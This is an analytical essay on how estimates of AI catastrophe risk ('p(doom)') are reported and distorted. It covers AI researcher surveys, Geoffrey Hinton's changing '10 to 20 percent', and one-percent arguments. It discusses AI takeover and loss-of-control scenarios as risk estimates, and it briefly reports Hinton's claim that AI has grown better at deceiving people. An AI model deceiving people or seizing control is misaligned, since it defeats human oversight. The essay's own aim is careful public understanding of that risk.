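Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology, made the figure famous in 2023. In the opening lines of their talk *The AI Dilemma*, they said that 50% of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". According to a transcript from The Singju Post, they repeated the sentence, then compared it to boarding a plane when half the engineers who made it say there is a 10% chance that "everybody goes down".

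Their sentence is closer to the questionnaire than many later versions because it keeps human inability to control AI as the cause. But it omits the alternative of permanent disempowerment, and so assigns the whole probability to extinction. It also generalises from 162 people to "AI researchers".

The comparison reached a larger audience on 24 March 2023, when the New York Times published an essay by the two men and the historian Yuval Harari. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) opens with the plane and then turns to the survey. It keeps the alternative to extinction that the talk had dropped. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) quotes the essay's sentence, in which half of the respondents see at least a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

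The essay has other errors. Harari and colleagues wrote that the survey had asked "over 700" people "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". More than 700 people took part, but only 162 were asked this question, and AI Impacts had chosen them because they had published at a conference, not because they worked at a leading company. The essay also leaves out the inability to control AI, so its sentence describes the first version of the question. The median answer to that version in 2022 was 5%, so fewer than half of the people who answered it gave 10% or more.

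*No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a critique, points out that the claim rests on only 162 answers, 81 of which were 10% or more. The critique divides the 162 by the 4,271 researchers AI Impacts contacted and calls the result a response rate of 4%. It also names Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who repeated the claim in Time magazine, among the people who relied on this question.

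That last step is unfair. AI Impacts replies that it showed each question to a random subset of respondents so that it could ask more questions, and that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. A random subset gives a less precise result than the whole sample, but not a more biased one. With 162 answers, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about eight points. In 2023 four times as many people answered the same question and 51% gave at least 10%, so the small number of answers did not make the earlier result misleading. The doubts about who takes part in the survey at all are more serious.

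The presenter Lester Holt gave a more careful version in an NBC interview, transcribed in *Video Link* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that "nearly half" of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad outcome like human extinction". That matches the 48% in the table, except that Holt left out the assumption that high-level machine intelligence exists. Raskin replied with the plane comparison, in which 50% of the engineers say there is a 10% chance of a crash that kills everyone. Within a few sentences, the audience had heard the careful version and a much simpler, more memorable one.

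The plane analogy implies a kind of knowledge that the respondents didn't have. Aircraft engineers can draw on tests and records of past crashes. Researchers who publish on machine learning have no such record, and only 10.3% of those in the 2023 survey said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The question that Harris and Raskin quote also has no deadline, whereas a flight lasts a few hours.

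The plane comparison also leaves out the benefits. Respondents in 2022 gave an average of 14% to extremely bad outcomes but 24% to extremely good ones. A passenger who needs urgent treatment at the destination may accept a flight that a tourist would refuse. Harris and Raskin could reply that nobody has asked the passengers, and later in the talk they say that "we are rapidly onboarding people onto this plane".

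Harris and Raskin's argument hardly depends on the 10%. If half the engineers said 10% and the other half said zero, the average would be 5%, and a commuter who took that plane every working day could expect to die within about a month. People would also refuse to board at 1%. Harris and Raskin therefore need only a probability higher than passengers would tolerate, whatever the 81 respondents meant by 10%.

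### How headlines changed the 2023 results

When AI Impacts released its 2023 results in January 2024, the headlines used the median instead. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes them as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. One example is Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*.

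Semafor's article then says that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat. In fact, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and many of them gave far more. The article also says that nearly 58% "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences", but the survey had not asked them to agree or disagree. Someone who answered 2% also believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, but is not counted in the 58%.

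BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* reports that "according to over 1,500" researchers there is a 5 percent chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. The 1,500 figure seems to come from the 58% of respondents, about 1,570 people, who gave a chance of at least 5%. The wording implies that they agreed on exactly 5%, and it presents their separate guesses as the actual chance.

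Academic writers have used a different average. Grey and Segerie write that AI researchers estimate "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". That figure comes from the third version of the direct question, which had a median of 5%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Grey and Segerie too leave out disempowerment. A reader who saw Semafor's headline and then their chapter would probably think that the danger had nearly tripled, or that two surveys disagreed.

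The loss of the words after "human extinction" may be the most consequential of these changes. AI Impacts chose the longer wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. It now admits that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for extinction itself. It also says there is some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents mentioned other dangers in their comments. If a researcher answers 10%, meaning a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 9% chance that people permanently lose power, then "a 10% chance of human extinction" overstates that researcher's estimate of extinction tenfold.

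Leaving out the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist can also inflate a figure. A researcher who answers 10% on that assumption, but doubts that such machines will ever exist, may put the overall chance well below 10%. A journalist who omits the assumption would still count that researcher among those who say ten percent.

A short sentence can report the result accurately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and it states the condition. It does so even though an alarming version would have helped its argument for halting the race to build superintelligence. AI Impacts wrote, in fewer words, that the median respondents gave 5% or more to "human extinction or similar" and that a third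 to a half of participants gave 10% or more.

Some of the changes made the results less alarming. The headline figure of 5%, a median, doesn't show that a large minority, or on one question a slight majority, answered at least 10%. BroBible's writer remarked that one might have expected a higher number. A reader who mistakes the median for a headcount will conclude that 95% of researchers aren't worried. Other changes made the researchers look more united than they were, without making the results clearly more or less alarming. In a profile of Grace for Time, Pillay (2024) wrote that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise AI safety research, but 70% had said that it should be prioritised more than it is.

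### Who took part and who refused

Several researchers told Scientific American that the survey leaned towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. The question with five outcomes does require that assumption, but the three direct questions do not, and they produced higher numbers.

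Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because it asked about extinction without naming a mechanism. A more specific question would not necessarily have produced lower estimates, though. The version of the question about inability to control AI at least pointed to a mechanism, and it had the highest median.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk, which they think comes at the expense of other issues. Some researchers also suspected that AI Impacts' framing of its questions had been influenced by money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement in which extinction from AI is a prominent concern. Grace answered that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues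 hold a wide range of views. AI Impacts adds in its *FAQ* that it spent about $100,000 of its funding on payments to respondents to reduce bias, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted a biased result.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation, and suspected that the people who answer such emails are more junior or keener to be heard. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability that people gave to extremely bad outcomes. That addresses her concern about junior respondents, but it doesn't show whether people who are keen to be heard answer differently.

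The low response rate matters most if worried people were more willing to answer. A commenter called lilly, in the discussion under Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, points out that some leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, compared with the survey's 15%. AI Impacts gives several reasons for thinking that the bias is small:

- The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
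- Respondents could get $50, so they had a reason to take part whatever they thought.
- About 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction.
- Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation should have lowered the results. There may also have been bias in the other direction. When AI Impacts asked people who refused to take part in 2024 for their reasons, only twelve answered, and two of them said they disliked the consequences of such research, including the attention it draws to long-term risks.

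In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much differing response rates could skew the result. Some demographic groups were about 1.5 times as likely as others to respond. If the same were true of worried researchers, he estimated, then 40% of respondents giving a probability of at least 10% might correspond to 30% of all researchers. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the share would fall to about 20%, but he thought so large an effect was implausible for a survey presented as being about progress in AI.

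Readers can check his method with simple arithmetic. If 31 of every 100 researchers are worried and they are 1.5 times as likely to answer, they count as 46.5 people against the other 69, or 40% of the answers. A moderate bias like this would still leave many worried researchers, but it could make the most quoted number, the median, wrong. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If they had been 1.5 times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be about 48%, and the real median would be slightly below 5%.

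### Whether 5% meant 5%

AI Impacts thinks it is unlikely that AI researchers who write "5%" mean something much smaller, even though the public's estimate of the risk fell to 1 in 30 million with a different format. A respondent who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to use a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many people also answered 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if those were failed attempts to write tiny numbers too. Researchers who had thought about the subject for longer gave similar or slightly higher numbers, but they should have given lower ones if estimates fall sharply as soon as people see examples of rare events.

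These arguments work well against the idea that respondents had a tiny probability in mind and wrote it down badly, but less well against the idea that they had no probability in mind. Joshua Blake, another commenter on the survey, guesses that many people put 5% to mean "small chance, don't know", much as people in other surveys write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty". *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* goes further and doubts that most machine-learning researchers have any mental state that a probability of AI catastrophe would represent, though they will give a number when surveyed.

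One of AI Impacts' own findings can support this view. People who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the whole group. AI Impacts takes this as evidence that activists did not produce the result, and it is good evidence of that. But if a person who can't remember considering a question gives the same answer as a person who has studied it, the answer may depend more on which small number sounds reasonable than on any study of the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that many highly skilled machine learning experts have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

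The median for "extremely bad" outcomes also stayed at 5% across the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between the last two, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and respondents moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence 13 years closer. One might expect a probability that responds to evidence to rise or fall after such news.

The answers behind the median did change, however. The share who gave at least a 50% chance to an extremely bad outcome rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. A median at a popular round number can stay the same even when many people change their minds. Grace and colleagues also mention a 2019 survey in which authors from the same two conferences gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%, rather than 5%.

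AI Impacts says that the numbers are rough estimates and that nobody should act on the exact values. It thinks they still show that the old assumption that AI researchers are all confident of safety is wrong. That conclusion would hold even if "5%" meant only "I can't rule this out", because a researcher who was confident of safety would have written zero.

### Three percent in London

A team at University College London asked a similar population a very different question and published what looks like the opposite result. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

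| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as evidence that existential risk gets too much attention. They criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters and for asking about extinction in a way that leaves no room for other concerns. The second complaint is only partly fair, since AI Impacts also asked respondents in its 2023 survey to rate eleven scenarios, most of them unrelated to extinction.

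The London survey has a lower response rate than the one its team criticises. O'Donovan and colleagues put the rate at 7.6%, counting everyone who started the questionnaire, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which fits the number of responses the London team analysed. The team did not pay respondents, and acknowledges that the people who chose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

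The small share for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. The AI Impacts question that produced "half say ten percent" was about humans being unable to control AI, leading to extinction or disempowerment. In London, answers on that subject could fall under existential risk, alignment and control, or disempowerment. Together these make up at most 8.4%, which would be close to the share for misinformation. But combining categories also raises the share for other worries. When the team combined four categories about how people use AI, the total was nearly 25%.

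Even without these adjustments, the two results are compatible. A researcher may think there is a 10% chance that AI ends in catastrophe and a 95% chance that it floods elections with false information. This person would give 10% as the probability of extinction but may well name misinformation as their greatest worry. The 2023 AI Impacts survey found this pattern in a single group of respondents. 86% of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario, although about half of the same population gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar.

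Karanam, a member of the London team, also presented the result in a way that reassures too much. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the question in the headline with "Our survey suggests not". But the survey asked for one main worry, so it can't show that the other 97% are unconcerned about extinction. If it could, it would also show that about 93% of AI researchers are unconcerned about jobs. Karanam does say that a larger group worried about the control of advanced AI, but people who read only the headline won't learn that.

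The two surveys are harder to reconcile if the percentages are degrees of belief that guide what people care about. A 5% chance that everyone alive will die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than most people would attribute to misinformation. Someone who held that belief and weighed dangers by probability and size should name extinction as their main worry, but few of the researchers in London did.

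One possible explanation is that people worry most about what they can see happening or could do something about, even if they sincerely believe in a worse danger. Many AI Impacts respondents may also have been thinking of disempowerment rather than death. The two samples overlap only partly, so the researchers who gave 10% in one survey may not be the ones who wrote about misinformation in the other. But the simplest explanation is that many researchers had not asked themselves the question before the survey and stopped thinking about it afterward.

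## Geoffrey Hinton's "10 to 20 percent"

Geoffrey Hinton's "10 to 20 percent" has become one of the best-known figures for p(doom). Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI, and he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Survey respondents rarely have to explain what they meant by a number, but Hinton has given his in public since 2023, often to interviewers who asked a follow-up question, so we can compare his answers.

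| Date | Event | Period | What Hinton said | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI wipes out humanity | none given | "not inconceivable" | admission of ignorance |
| 2023 | catastrophic outcome | none given | about 10% | unclear |
| 2024 | existential threat | none given | above 50%, but he tells people 10–20% | own credence, then one adjusted for disagreement |
| December 2024 | human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | adjusted credence |
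| April 2025 | AI takes control | none given | between 1% and 99%, with 10–20% as a "wild guess" | threshold claim, then rough or adjusted credence |
| July 2025 | AI kills everyone | 20 years | about 20% | rough credence |
| December 2025 | AI takes over the world | none given | 10–20% | unclear |
| September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10 years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | rough credence |
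| October 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | coming decades | 10–20% | threshold claim |

The last column is a matter of judgment, and several of the statements fit more than one reading.

### "Not inconceivable"

In an interview that CBS published on 25 March 2023, Brook Silva-Braga asked Hinton what the chances were of AI "just wiping out humanity" and whether they could put a number on it. According to the transcript in the forum post *Geoffrey Hinton*, he answered that it was somewhere between zero and 100 percent, laughed, and then said, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say."

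Hinton named a grave event, declined to give odds, and then discussed how to prevent it, which is close to what Kent wanted analysts to do with "possible". The post concluded that the interview was weak evidence of what Hinton believed. The probability he assigned might be below 1% or above 10%, and he might not have wanted a number on the record.

Later that year, Hinton put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 10%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). But the purpose he described to an interviewer for the University of Toronto doesn't require a number. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," he said. "I'm just sounding the alarm."

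### Saying less than he thinks

In 2024 Hinton said in a recorded conversation, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%", referring to the existential threat. He said he doesn't give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10 to 20% was a plausible figure that took account of the opinions of everybody he knew.

Lowering a figure for this reason can be sound. Suppose two equally good doctors examine the same scan, and one puts the chance of a tumour at 60% while the other puts it at 10%. Neither has reason to trust their own judgment more just because it is theirs. Each may have noticed something the other missed, so each should move towards the other's figure. Hinton is in a similar position, since some people who know the technology about as well as he does, such as Yann LeCun, think the danger is tiny.

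The simplest way to make the adjustment is to take an average. If Hinton's own figure is 60% and nine equally well-informed colleagues average 10%, the average for all ten people is 15%, the middle of his range. Believing 60% but reporting 15% is a large concession, because it means giving one's own opinion at most a quarter of the weight, even if everyone else says zero. Hinton may regard himself as one voice among many, or he may have wanted to avoid sounding extreme, or both.

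Deference makes less sense if the other people have not examined the arguments or have money at stake in the answer. It also fails if they got their figures from Hinton, because he would then be partly deferring to himself.

Listeners need to know when an expert has already adjusted an estimate toward other experts' views, because otherwise they may make the same adjustment again. For example, a minister might consult three experts whose own estimates are 60%, 10% and 5%, which average 25%. The first expert has already talked to the other two and reports 25%, while the others report their own estimates. The minister averages 25%, 10% and 5% and gets about 13%, roughly half the true average, because the two sceptics' views are counted twice.

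The minister may also want to know what one expert concluded from the evidence before considering other experts' opinions. For that purpose, the right answer is 60%, not 25%. Hinton avoided both problems in 2024 by giving two numbers and explaining how they related. In most later interviews he gave only the lower one, so listeners had no way of knowing that he had once put his own figure above 50%.

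It is less clear which of the two figures is his credence. If he accepts the argument for deference, he believes 10 to 20% all things considered, and "more than 50%" is what he would believe on his own evidence alone. But people who accept such an argument don't usually say they "actually think" the number they would have reached without deferring.

### The rise that journalists announced

The BBC's Today programme interviewed Hinton in December 2024, with the former British chancellor Sajid Javid as guest editor. *AI vs hoomans* (2024), a blog post that copies a news report, quotes the exchange. Asked whether he had changed his view that there was a one in ten chance of an AI apocalypse, Hinton replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%." Javid remarked that the estimate was going up. "If anything," Hinton said, adding that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves.

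Macao News (2024) reported that Hinton had "shortened the odds" of AI destroying humanity and "upped his previous prediction" from 10% to as much as 20%. Hinton's phrase "if anything" partly supports this, but his first words were "not really", and the bottom of his range was still 10%. The range also wasn't new, since Elon Musk had attributed it to him that March.

The two figures are also for different events. The earlier 10% was for a catastrophic outcome, with no deadline, while the new range was for human extinction within three decades. Extinction is only one kind of catastrophe, so someone who used to give catastrophe a 10% chance and now gives extinction the same chance would have become more pessimistic. Macao News could reasonably have argued for a rise on those grounds, but it would have had to explain that the question had changed.

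Nearly two years later, 凤凰网 still said Hinton had raised his number a year after first stating it. This matters because Maglio and Polman's experiment showed that news of a rise in probability makes a disaster feel closer.

### A "wild guess" about a takeover

Silva-Braga interviewed Hinton again for CBS in April 2025, and Nolan quotes the interview in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Hinton said the chance of AI far outgrowing human intelligence and seizing control was almost certainly between 1% and 99%, and that nearly all experts would accept this. He then said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Musk that it was "sort of 10% to 20%", which he called a "wild guess".

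The first claim, a range from 1% to 99%, excludes very little. In odds, 1% is 1 to 99 and 99% is 99 to 1, so the top of the range is almost ten thousand times the bottom. It is a threshold claim, meant to show that the danger can't be dismissed. Hinton then compared AI to a cute tiger cub, and said that you should worry unless you can be very sure it won't want to kill you when it grows up. On that argument, a person who is merely unsure has reason to worry, whether the figure is 10% or 20%.

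It is doubtful that nearly all experts agree. LeCun's figure is far below 1%, and according to TechSpot, he called the alleged threat "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament fit Hinton's claim better, since their median estimate was above 1% even for extinction, a narrower event than a takeover.

The difference between takeover and extinction affects the second claim too. In Paul Christiano's estimates, most people die in half of AI takeovers. If the same proportion held for Hinton, a 10 to 20% chance of takeover would mean only a 5 to 10% chance of mass death. Hinton had given the same numbers on the BBC four months earlier, so someone who had heard him then would have noticed no change.

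The coverage made Hinton's guess sound firmer. TechSpot's opening paragraph reports him as saying "there is a 10 to 20 percent chance" of AI eventually taking control, and the words "wild guess" don't appear until the eighth paragraph. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* says he "estimates" the risk. NDTV's headline, *'Godfather Of AI' Reveals The Odds Of Humanity Being Overrun By Machines*, goes furthest, because "reveals" implies that somebody had already worked out the odds.

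Interviewers sometimes supplied the number themselves. On 9 July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson told Hinton that, judging by his public comments, he put the risk of something catastrophic at about 20% in the next 20 years, and asked if that was correct. Hinton answered, "More or less, yes. Obviously, these numbers are all just gut feelings," according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He added that there was no really good way to estimate any of them.

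Thompson then asked whether the tiger had a 20% chance of devouring everyone or was certain to devour 20% of people, and Hinton confirmed that he meant the first. So within a minute Hinton had accepted 20% both for "something catastrophic" and for the death of everyone. Both answers could be right only if he thought nearly every catastrophe would kill everyone. More likely, he wasn't distinguishing between the two. Digital Watch's summary of the session describes Hinton as "estimating" a 20% chance and doesn't mention that the figure came from Thompson.

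In the same conversation, Hinton discussed his 2016 prediction that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. He said he had been wrong by about a factor of three, then added that he didn't mean exactly three. That error concerned a date, not a probability, but it shows how loosely he uses numbers in conversation. If his 20% were equally loose, and the odds could be three times higher or lower, it would cover probabilities from about 8% to about 43%.

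By December 2025 Hinton was more worried than before, because AI had developed faster than he anticipated and had become better at reasoning and at deceiving people. He said this in a CNN interview, according to Storyboard18, and again gave a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking over the world. Someone who learns mostly bad news should raise their estimate. Hinton's may have risen within the range, for example from 12% to 18%, and an estimate that takes account of other people's views may also stay the same if those people have not changed their minds. But it is equally possible that "10 to 20 percent" had become a stock answer that he no longer recalculated.

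### Ten years instead of thirty

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10% within the next decade". He was supporting Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned with a similar warning. The next day the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton about that figure.

Hinton replied that humanity had never created beings that might soon be smarter than itself, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026). He said, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), adds that he thought it would be silly to say 1%. He also said he used to think such a disaster could happen within 30 to 50 years, then within 10 to 20,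 and now within perhaps ten or less.

Ten percent over a decade is a higher estimate than the 10 to 20% over thirty years that Hinton gave in December 2024, although it sounds like the low end of that range. If the risk were the same in every decade, the earlier estimate would be about 3.5 to 7% per decade. The 20% over twenty years that he accepted in July 2025 would be about 11% per decade, almost the same as the new figure. A risk of 10% per decade adds up to about 27% over thirty years. The risk is probably not spread so evenly, and Hinton was reacting to somebody else's number, so he may not have considered the conversion. Even so, journalists had better grounds in September 2026 than in December 2024 to report that his odds had risen.

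His remark about 1% also shows that the number is more than a signal that the danger is serious. Someone who used "ten percent" only as a signal would have no reason to object to "one percent", as long as listeners still took the danger seriously. Hinton put the minimum at 1% in April 2025 and rejected 1% as too low in September 2026. He seems to have a fairly firm lower bound and a vague upper bound.

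The News International wrote that Hinton had told the BBC there was "over a 10% probability" of extinction within ten years, but quoted him as saying 10%. It took the word "over" from Hubinger's post. 凤凰网 attributed the "over 10%" to Coxon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Hinton's cautious words but left out his statement that nobody knows how to make such an estimate.

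### The reply to Jensen Huang

Two weeks later Jensen Huang, the head of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, criticised Hinton by name on a New York Times podcast. "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions," he said, as quoted in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). He called the 10 to 20% figure "not grounded on science" and, according to 凤凰网, added that a number does not become scientific just because a scientist says it. Huang also called predictions of AI doom "hurtful", according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026).

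Hinton's radiologist forecast was wrong, but humanity's survival until 2026 does not refute a 10 to 20% chance of extinction over the coming decades. Huang's other criticism is stronger, though Hinton had already conceded most of it by calling his numbers gut feelings and a wild guess. Both men agree that no scientific method produced the figure, but they disagree about whether someone without such a method should state one at all.

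Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October 2026. Constantin reports that he said he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, and that people wouldn't get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. According to 凤凰网, he also said that he gives a number to show that the risk is serious, and that nobody knows how serious it is.

This is his clearest statement of a threshold claim. The bus example works for any probability that passengers would refuse, including 1%, so it doesn't depend on the 10%. It is also consistent with his September answer, because a person can hold a rough credence and mention it only to show that it is high enough to matter. As of October 2026, people were still citing 10 to 20% over the coming decades, and Hinton was asking them not to treat it as a forecast. 凤凰网 nevertheless presents the range in its headline as his reply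 to Huang, writing that the probability of AI wiping out humanity "is" 10% to 20%.

### Musk, Amodei and researchers at Anthropic

Hinton and Musk have each cited the other for the same range. At a conference in March 2024, Musk said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Hinton that it was about 10 or 20%. In April 2025, Hinton told CBS that he agreed with Musk. Someone who heard both might think they had reached the same figure independently, but at least one of them was repeating the other. They also gave the range for different events, Musk for the end of humanity and Hinton for AI taking control.

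At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The phrase could cover extinction, a dictatorship that relies on AI or a disastrous war, and he set no deadline. He could therefore put the chance of extinction well below Hinton's 10%, so ranking the two men by their percentages could give the wrong order for how likely each thinks extinction is.

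Hubinger's statement is easier to interpret than either. He named the event (the death of all humans) and the period (a decade), and "I personally think" indicates that he had not adjusted the figure for other people's opinions. According to Gaydio, he also distinguished present models, whose risk he called low, from the superintelligence that might follow if AI builds smarter versions of itself. He left the upper end open, since "greater than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. He may have meant 10% as a threshold high enough to justify the warning.

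News organisations made Hubinger's claim sound stronger or weaker than it was. Gaydio's report begins "There is a more than 10% chance" and names him only at the end of the sentence, so his opinion first appears as a fact. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) weakened the claim, saying that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. A one-in-a-billion chance is also non-zero, so readers could not tell from that sentence that a senior researcher put the chance above one in ten. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* kept the figure but described Hubinger as a former Anthropic employee, which made the warning appear to come from someone who had left the company.

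In the same week, Christiano described the risk in words, though he had earlier given separate estimates for takeover and mass death to the nearest percentage point. Semafor quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The event and the period are fairly clear, and the tone is more urgent than that of his earlier list. But "meaningful risk" does not show whether he has raised his 22% estimate for AI takeover or now thinks the same danger is closer.

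## "Even one percent": small probabilities as claims that a danger must be taken seriously

Some people make the point of Hinton's bus comparison more directly, by saying that we must act even if the chance of disaster is only one percent. They are granting a sceptic a low number rather than giving their own estimate, and claiming that even this number is above the threshold for action. Whether they are right depends mostly on what "act" means.

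### Cheney's one percent

The best-known political version comes from Dick Cheney, US vice president under George W. Bush. In November 2001, officials told him that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists a few weeks before the attacks of 11 September. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in a 2006 book and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview, *The One Percent Doctrine*. In his account, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance of the scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear bomb, officials had to "treat it as a certainty" when they decided how to respond, and that the matter was not about "our analysis".

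Cheney claimed both that a 1% chance is high enough to require a response and that the response should be the same as it would be at 100%. The second claim does not follow from the first. Suppose that scientists who help al-Qaeda have a one in ten chance of bringing about a nuclear explosion that costs $5 trillion, and that some operation would halve that chance. If there is a 1% chance that they are helping, the chance of an explosion is 0.1%, and the operation is worth up to $2.5 billion, enough for a great deal of surveillance and questioning. If officials treat the help as certain, the operation appears to be worth up to $250 billion, which is closer to the cost of a war.

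Most of the criticism concerned the second claim. In a London Review of Books review of *Worst-Case Scenarios*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Jeremy Waldron argued that Cheney's rule justifies torture. Some people would allow torture if they knew that a prisoner could reveal the location of a hidden nuclear bomb. Under the rule, they would have to allow it whenever there was a small but significant chance that such a bomb existed and that the prisoner knew where it was. Waldron also applied the rule to Iraq. Few of the people who thought Saddam Hussein might have weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance as low as 1%, so under the rule they had to act, and the war that followed killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis.

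According to Waldron, Sunstein himself objects that the rule gives too little weight to the drawbacks of the response. Governments that try to prevent one disaster can cause or worsen others, which he calls substitute risks. For example, if a regulator delays a drug for fear of side effects, people go on dying of the disease in the meantime. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), Mueller and Stewart quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier's similar point that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant could melt down, but without the plant the country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy.

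Nobody could follow Cheney's rule consistently. A government facing a hundred unrelated threats, each with a 1% chance, should expect about one of them to come true, but under the rule it must prepare for all hundred as if they were certain. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), a review of Suskind's book, notes that the Bush administration had obviously not treated every one-percent threat that way. According to Cayman Compass' *Going Cheney on climate*, Sunstein pointed out that environmentalists used the same reasoning about climate change. But the United States did very little about climate change, even though the Iraq war had already cost it more than the Kyoto Protocol on emissions was expected to, as Sunstein (2007) notes in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*. Both dangers passed the one-percent test, so the difference in response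 must have had another cause.

### The same argument about AI

Yoshua Bengio has made the one-percent argument repeatedly. According to Futurism's *Final Destination*, he told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that catastrophes such as extinction are so bad that "even if there was only a 1 percent chance" of one, it would be unacceptable. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he said the same of a 1% chance "that we all die". The 1% is a concession to doubters, since at least one published list puts his own estimate at 20%.

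In the interview, Bengio made the modest request that people try several technical approaches to making AI safe, even without a guarantee that any of them would work. These included the research programme at his organisation LawZero, which had raised about $35 million. He also asked AI companies to stop designing the next generation of AI with systems they cannot trust. Complying might cost the companies far more than $35 million, so a probability that justifies funding LawZero does not necessarily justify this second request.

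Critics of p(doom) can accept that even a small probability would be enough to take the danger seriously. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that no current estimate should influence policy. But they concede that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority for society. They add that even a 1% risk to billions of lives means an enormous expected loss, and that governments that believed in such a risk should raise spending on prevention by orders of magnitude and consider measures as drastic as stopping AI development. They intend this as a warning that a number nobody can support would have drastic consequences for policy. But extra spending and a halt have very different downsides, and the probability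 that justifies one may not justify the other.

### How high the probability has to be

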